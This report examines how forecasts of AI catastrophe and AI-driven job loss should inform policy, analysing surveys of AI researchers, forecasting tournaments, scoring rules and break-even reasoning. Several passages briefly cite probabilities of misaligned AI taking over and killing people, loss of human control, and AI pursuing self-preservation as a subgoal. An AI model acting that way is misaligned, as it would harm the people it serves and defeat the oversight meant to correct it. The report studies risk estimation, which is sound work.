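# How Far Forecasts of AI Catastrophe and AI Job Loss Should Shape Policy

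## What the forecasts say and what policy needs from them

Most forecasts about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) concern catastrophe or job loss. A catastrophe forecast is a stated probability that AI will cause mass death, human extinction or permanent human disempowerment by a given date. A job-loss forecast is a prediction of how AI will change employment. Some of the best-known forecasts of both kinds come from people who build AI. Governments have to decide how much weight to give these forecasts.

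In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The post set off public alarm, as Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* cites both Amodei's prediction and a forecast from the bank Goldman Sachs of roughly half a percentage point of extra unemployment while workers adjust.

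Hubinger gave a probability for an event that has never happened, while Amodei gave a figure for something governments measure every month but didn't say how likely it was. Policymakers need to know exactly what each forecaster meant before either forecast can guide a decision.

### What people mean by catastrophe

People in the field often call their personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term has no fixed definition or time frame. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the things it can mean: the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or the chance that, if someone builds an AI with general human-level abilities, people die soon afterward.

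Forecasting studies have to use stricter definitions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than 10% of the population within five years as a catastrophe. Perhaps nothing in recorded history would meet even the definition of catastrophe, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades.

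Permanent disempowerment is a separate outcome in which people survive but lose meaningful influence over their future and the means to win it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this need not begin with a sudden disaster. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that analysts worry at least as much about such outcomes as about extinction, which is why many prefer the wider term "existential catastrophe".

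Other studies use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in which a "catastrophic" outcome could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. That financial threshold is about five times the nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. A loss of that size would be serious, but very different from the death of 800 million people.

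Forecasts can vary widely with the threshold for catastrophe, even when the same people make them. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The experts' figure for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same year was 2%.

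One person's estimates for different outcomes can vary almost as much as estimates from different people. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out the estimates published by Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop a training method behind ChatGPT. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That figure is higher because it also covers futures in which people live on, such as a permanent dystopia.

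The probability of AI takeover also differs from the probability of extinction. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized power, the expected death toll would be about half of the people alive, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. Someone who held that view and gave takeover a 20% chance would put the chance of extinction by that route at 5%.

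These distinctions are easily lost in retelling. In an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amodei gave a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* fairly describes this as a chance of "a catastrophic outcome", but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to Amodei a 25% chance of human extinction. Dates also get changed, as when Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly and a few lines later gives it as "by 2030".

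### What people mean by job loss

People often confuse four measures of AI's effect on work. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 570 have jobs and 30 are looking for work. Those 600 people are the labor force, so the labor force participation rate is 60% and the unemployment rate is 30 out of 600, or 5%.

Suppose a new AI system could perform half the tasks of 200 of the workers. Their jobs would be exposed to AI, even if none were ever lost, because exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could perform or speed up. If employers then used the system to cut 60 jobs, those cuts would be displacement, the loss of particular jobs to automation, whatever happens to the workers afterwards.

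If all 60 displaced workers find other work, unemployment stays at 5%. If all 60 keep looking without success, it rises to 15%. If all 60 give up looking, unemployment rises only to 5.6%, while labor force participation drops from 60% to 54%. The same displacement can therefore raise the unemployment rate by ten percentage points or barely change it. Employers can also shrink their workforce without displacing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. Transformer quotes reports of this from businesses to the US Federal Reserve.

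Amodei's forecast combines two of these measures, job losses and the unemployment rate. Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear without unemployment reaching 10–20% if the people affected moved to other work or stopped looking. His 10–20% is also a level of unemployment, whereas Goldman Sachs forecast an increase of half a point. US unemployment starts from just under 5%, so Amodei's range means an increase of about 5 to 15 points.

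### Conditions and averages

An unconditional forecast accounts for every way events might go, while a conditional forecast assumes that something else happens first. In November 2026, Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, wrote that "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown" the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity before the end of 2030 is about 50%. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) includes that condition, but the Deccan Chronicle headline *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits it.

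Assuming no slowdown can change a forecast a good deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the risk at 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. The unconditional forecast is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, which is 34%.

The panel's answers show the same effect on a smaller scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. The estimate is 5% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. A reader who is confident that progress will be rapid should use the 5% rather than the unconditional 2%.

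A group's forecast also depends on how its answers are averaged. Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 3.5% and 45%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%, while the mean, the sum divided by five, is 10%. The fifth expert accounts for nearly all of the difference, since the mean of the other four answers is 1.25%.

Both averages are defensible. The median describes a typical respondent and ignores how high the highest answers go. The mean gives every answer equal weight, which is reasonable for someone who has no idea which of the five to trust, but one extreme answer can change it a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians, while the survey of 272 experts reports means, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. So the researchers differed in how they averaged answers as well as in what they counted as a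 catastrophe.

### How to score a forecast

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying expert prediction, found that many forecasts are too vague to check. According to Harford, Tetlock solved this by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting for the result. With enough such forecasts, researchers can test whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the events they gave a 10% chance happen.

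A scoring rule grades forecasts once the outcomes are known. The Brier score for a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect score is 0, and worse forecasts get more negative scores. Here are the scores for a 10% forecast and a 1% forecast under both rules.

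| Forecast | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event | Log score, no event | Log score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and the event happens, the first person's penalty is about a fifth larger than the second's on the Brier score but twice as large on the logarithmic score. The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the forecast probability approaches zero. The logarithmic score is therefore the more demanding test for forecasts of rare disasters.

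Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected penalty is smallest when p equals q.

If extinction occurred, nobody would be alive to calculate the scores in the "event" columns. If it did not, the two forecasters' Brier scores would differ by less than 0.01, so a decade of survival would barely help show which forecaster was more accurate. Forecasting smaller losses of money or life as well, which Harford mentions, would partly address this problem, because people can observe those losses and may learn something from them about the larger risks. Job-loss forecasts are easier to check because official statistics will show whether unemployment reached 10% by the stated year.

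### The three quantities a policy decision needs

A policymaker needs to know how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how much a given policy would reduce it, so even a well-defined and well-calibrated probability is not enough to choose a policy. If a policy lowers the probability of a harm from p₀ to p₁, and the harm would cause a loss of L, then the expected benefit is (p₀ − p₁) × L. The policymaker can compare that benefit with the policy's cost.

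The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The arithmetic is right, and it shows why small probabilities of enormous harms attract so much attention. But the result depends entirely on the 0.1%, which is an assumption.

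Published forecasts usually give only the likelihood of an outcome. Hubinger's post gives a probability and an outcome but no estimate of what any law would change. Amodei's unemployment forecast gives a size but no probability, and it also lacks an estimate of what a policy would change.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* is an exception. It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the likelihood at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. The figure fell back to 0.4% if models were also protected against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and companies that sell synthetic genetic material were legally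 required to screen customers and orders.

A fall of 0.85 percentage points, multiplied by 100,000 deaths, comes to at least 850 expected deaths avoided per year. A government can compare that with the cost of screening. The inputs are still opinions, and the experts did poorly on one forecast that the researchers could check. Most expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an existing model could already do so.

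Noetel also reports that, under business as usual, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in 2025–2030. With "pragmatic mitigations", the number fell to five. This suggests that the experts think action would help, but the mitigations are a bundle of unspecified cost-effective efforts, so a legislature cannot use the result to decide which bill to pass.

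Conditional forecasts don't reliably fill this gap. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) explains that they can reflect the circumstances that lead to a policy as well as the policy's effects. For example, forecasters might expect a bad economy if the Democrats win the next election, either because they think the Democrats would harm the economy or because they think voters would elect them if the economy were already bad. Likewise, if governments would halt AI development only after a frightening accident, forecasters might give a high risk of catastrophe in worlds with a halt, even if the halt made people safer. Policymakers need to know a policy's causal effect, which is harder to estimate.

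A policymaker can sometimes calculate a break-even probability, which is how likely a harm must be for a policy to pay for itself. If the harm would cause a loss L, and a policy costing C would remove a fraction r of the risk, the break-even probability is C ÷ (r × L). A $10 billion program that would halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss breaks even at 2%. Forecasters who put the probability at 3% and at 30% should both support the program, but forecasters at 1% and 10% should disagree about whether to fund it.

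### The dispute over using the forecasts

Some people want the forecasts at the center of policy. MIT's researchers argue that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and require action. The comparison with other dangerous industries is persuasive, though less so for AI risks that count as catastrophic only because of financial losses. Gowers argues that with stakes this high, not knowing how worried to be is a good reason for more people to think seriously about the problem.

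Others consider the numbers overstated or unusable. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasts it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a century of safety records. Shendruk also suspects that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is causing now. Even Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put p(doom) at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is "just making a wild guess", Axios reports. Critics of the job-loss forecasts can cite Goldman Sachs, which has said that predictions of a falling need for human labor have a poor track record.

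A third group prefers policies that do not depend on who is right. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They never asked what kind of machine would supply it, so even an accurate forecast would have missed the arrival of laptops and game consoles. On jobs, Transformer suggests stronger safety nets, support for retraining and close monitoring of the labor market, which would help after a mild disruption and leave options open for a severe one. This approach works best for cheap measures. A long halt to AI development, or a permanent income for everyone whose work has lost its value, would cost so much that the case for either depends heavily on which forecast is more accurate.

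## Surveys of AI researchers about catastrophe

In January 2024, news outlets reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The number came from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers objected to how the group obtained it.

### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

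*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The team tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. They found 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) responded.

Nearly all respondents answered two questions about very bad outcomes. One asked them to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, using one of three wordings assigned at random.

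| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same outcome through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
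| An "extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming machines can do every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. On the question about long-run impact, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The headlines mentioned only extinction, but the question also covered permanent disempowerment, so a respondent who feared disempowerment but not extinction could also have answered 5%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the method, lead researcher Katja Grace concedes that the answers don't show how much of the probability belongs to extinction, and that the share may be low.

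The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, according to the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The paper also cites a 2019 survey of 524 participants by Zhang and colleagues, in which the median was 2%. AI Impacts ran its own survey again in 2024 and announced that results were "coming soon", but it doesn't appear to have published them. Its newest published figures therefore date from when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

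### How wording changes the answers

Loss of human control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while those asked about AI advances in general gave 5%. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

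The answers about automation were even less consistent. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116, 69 years later. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

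The questions about tasks and occupations both concerned what would be feasible, regardless of whether employers would adopt it. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and people asked about all occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Grace and colleagues do not know whether either difference explains the gap between the answers.

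The format of the question also affected the answers. Some respondents were given years and estimated the probability that machines could do every task by then, while others were given probabilities and estimated the years by which they would be reached. The 50% point was 34 years away for the first group and 17 years away for the second. A government that relied on this survey to plan for automation could therefore expect to have 17 years or twice that, depending on which group's answers it used.

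Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the survey questions after reading them. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who already fear an existential risk, and that some made respondents assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. The question about long-run impact does contain that assumption, but the three wordings of the extinction question don't, and they produced higher means, so the assumption probably didn't inflate the results.

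Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey, partly because the questions named no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. That is a fair criticism of the general wording, but the wording about control named a vague cause and respondents gave higher estimates, so more detail wouldn't necessarily have lowered the estimates.

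Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding, some of which came from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on danger from AI. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please any funder because money for such surveys is easy to find, and that it spends much of the money on paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. Half of the respondents also answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before extinction came up.

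In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Simple rounding is therefore an unlikely explanation for the 5%. But the experiment raises the possibility that many people have no settled probability in mind and give whatever number the question's format suggests. AI researchers may be somewhat less susceptible to this because they work with numbers every day. Grace knew of no replication of the experiment's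 result.

### Why only 3% call it their greatest worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) object to asking researchers for probabilities because doing so treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. The team instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024. Invitations went to 99,516 people with papers on a preprint site, with no payment offered. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses analyzed were 4.3% of the number invited.

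Of the 3,718 people who answered the question about their greatest worry, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. O'Donovan and colleagues call the low figure for existential risk a corrective to the field of AI safety, which in their view concentrates on distant and speculative dangers.

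This result is consistent with the median of 5%. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and the chance of widespread AI-generated misinformation at 95%, and all worry most about misinformation. The median probability of catastrophe is then 5%, though nobody names catastrophe as their greatest worry. The UCL question asked people to rank their worries, and many people rank a likely harm that has already begun above a much larger one that probably won't happen.

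Grace and colleagues report that 1,345 respondents to an AI Impacts survey rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. Of these respondents, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh.

The results are still a little hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of extinction would mean 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who took that figure literally would have good reason to put extinction first. Few did, which suggests that many researchers aren't confident in their 5% estimate or give little weight to events that seem far away. The samples also differ, since UCL's included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who only use it.

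The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They put another 4.0% under "alignment and control", 2.0% under "advanced AI" and 1.0% under "disempowerment". Together, the four categories cover up to 10.4% of the answers, about the same share as malicious use. The share concerned with catastrophe may be lower, because an answer could receive up to three labels and some of these answers had little to do with catastrophe. Karanam, the team's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

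Half of the respondents thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, which usually means AI with human-level abilities in every domain. Of the people who held this view, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who rejected it. Disagreement about catastrophe therefore partly reflects disagreement about how capable AI will become.

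### Who answers

Most of the people invited to either survey did not respond. In the AI Impacts survey, 15% responded, and about half of them put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or more. The share of all the researchers contacted who hold that view could therefore be anywhere from about 7.5%, if every nonrespondent would have given a lower figure, to about 92.5%, if every nonrespondent would have given 5% or more. The responses alone can't narrow that range, so applying the result to everyone contacted requires assuming that the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

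AI Impacts has some good evidence that its respondents represent AI researchers generally. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about those impacts, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was still 5%, and people who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey to warn about it.

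Some groups were less likely to respond than others, but these differences wouldn't all skew the results in the same direction. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often than average, but they gave higher estimates of the risk.

Skeptics who don't respond are harder to account for. About 15% of the people who looked at AI Impacts' questions left without answering any, but their answers could not have changed the result much. If all of them, like Dietterich, had doubted the premise and would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, including them would have lowered the share of people giving 5% or more from 58% to 49%, and the median would have been just below 5%.

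The many researchers who never opened the survey could have skewed its results. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people with fewer emails to answer. She may be right, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of an extremely bad outcome. This kind of bias is more of a concern in the UCL survey, which had a lower response rate, and O'Donovan's team accepts that its respondents are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

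Estimates of catastrophe can depend heavily on who is surveyed. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and work on existential risk, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability given for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so the figures cover every cause. They also combine extinction with disempowerment, and one respondent who saw a significant chance of disempowerment put extinction below 10%. The organizers warned that their sample probably leans towards people who have already decided that these risks deserve special attention.

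The audience at a public event at Harvard University gave an even higher average, putting the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% before the event began, compared with AI Impacts' 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Selection explains only part of the difference. People who choose to attend an event about existential risk are more likely than most to worry about it, but the organizers had also adapted AI Impacts' general wording, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. A headline that "experts" see a 25% chance of disaster could be accurate about the summit but five times too high for AI researchers in general.

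### Expertise in AI and expertise in forecasting

Another possibility is that AI researchers underrate the danger because they don't know the arguments for it. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people who work on AI, about 10% of the 1,090 contacted. Two thirds were academics, and about 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship program where Field did the project.

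Field asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Some 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which is wrong, since at least 37% knew a little about it.)

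Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field had respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and found no clear change in their views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the claim that better information would settle the disagreement.

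The survey also suggests that the two sides overlap. Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least 20% agreed with both statements.

Even researchers who know all the arguments may be poor forecasters. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, citing earlier studies in which specialists made poor predictions about their own subjects. They add that the average of many unreliable guesses can still be fairly accurate, which is true when the errors point in different directions and cancel out. If a question's wording biases everyone's answers in the same direction, averaging does not remove the error. The 69-year gap on automation remained after the answers were averaged.

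AI Impacts defends surveying researchers anyway, arguing that governments have to guess about the future and that the guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Grace also argues that the survey disproves the common reassurance that nobody who works on AI is worried about extinction.

The survey is much better evidence that concern about AI catastrophe isn't a fringe view than it is for any particular probability. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a disaster on the scale of extinction. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But thousands of researchers who have read the same papers and followed the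 same debates don't provide thousands of independent pieces of evidence. A government that put 5% into a break-even calculation would be treating a measure of how widespread the concern is as a measure of how large the risk is.

Surveys are better suited to finding out what researchers want. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 70% of respondents said society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Respondents were divided over speed, with 35% saying slower progress would be best for humanity's future and 38% preferring faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differed, so the figures can't show how far opinion has moved. Still, a legislator who proposes limits on AI development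 shouldn't assume that most AI researchers would object.

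## Forecasting tournaments and panels on catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get more careful forecasts than surveys do, since most people who answer a survey spend a few minutes on each question and nobody checks their answers later. The tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change.

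### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. The organizers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams to discuss the questions and revise their answers. Next, they merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the members debated and revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

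According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses some of the forecasts, there were 59 questions and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. All participants had to forecast the main catastrophes. The other questions mostly concerned nearer-term events, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost by 2024.

The organizers paid for persuasion as well as accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped them most, and the winners received cash. For questions about the near future, the organizers set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a scoring rule. They couldn't do this for questions about 2100, because a small payment 78 years away would motivate few people.

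For those questions they used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to research a question carefully has a reason to do the same.

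In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modeling suggests 500 million. They could win by agreeing on any of these, even the lazy guess. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, and believe that serious work leads everyone to the same number, their best choice is to do it too.

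The researchers tested the method on about 1,500 members of the public, using short-term questions they could later check. People paid to match superforecasters' predictions were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people with no such incentive. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. It is weaker evidence that the method works for questions about extinction, because the theory assumes that careful forecasters will reach similar answers. If all the superforecasters made the same mistake, the method would reward people for predicting that mistake.

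Participants also stated their own beliefs about each long-term risk, with no payment for accuracy. The organizers mainly reported those answers, so the tournament's best-known figures don't depend on reciprocal scoring.

Reciprocal scoring may be more useful for comparing policies. Karger and colleagues had superforecasters estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19 if the government adopted each one immediately and nothing else changed. These are estimates of each policy's causal effect, which ordinary conditional forecasts don't reliably give. A government could ask forecasters the same kind of question about a proposed AI law.

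### What experts and superforecasters predicted

These are the median forecasts for disasters caused by AI, with the number of people who answered in brackets.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
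| Human extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Human extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but by 2100 it is only about 8 times as high, so in relative terms the two groups disagree more about the near future.

People within each group also disagreed. The highest superforecaster estimate for extinction by 2030 was 10%, which is 100,000 times the group's median of one in a million. The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 came from only 29 people and fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, while the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%.

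The gap between the groups shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, though the experts' figure was still about eight times higher. Karger doubts that persuasion explains much of the narrowing. More experts than superforecasters dropped out, and growing public attention to AI safety may have reassured some of those who stayed.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-term but not short-term forecasts, and overestimated how worried others were. But the superforecasters faced just as little risk of embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100, so the same bias could have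 kept their estimates too low.

Specialists and superforecasters both put extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, at about 0.004% by 2100, so the experts weren't simply exaggerating every rare danger. The two groups also had fairly similar expectations about AI's abilities, with experts expecting advanced AI by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. They differed much more about its effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%.

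How the organizers recruited participants may have influenced both medians. They found experts through laboratories, think tanks and personal contacts, and some of the experts had ties to effective altruism. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters had declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Including people like them would probably have lowered the superforecasters' median. The most worried experts, however, may have been too busy to join. Karger points out that the true probability could therefore lie outside the range from 0.38% to 3%.

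### How accurate the forecasts were

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts, counting each date separately. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
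| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This is a good reason not to defer to superforecasters about how fast AI will improve. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the four results would favor the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but faster progress in language models lay behind all of them, so the real advantage is much smaller. The experts also did badly, since they expected most of these results not to happen.

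On climate technology, the experts' optimism made them less accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, which would have made their AI forecasts more accurate even if they understood AI no better than the superforecasters did.

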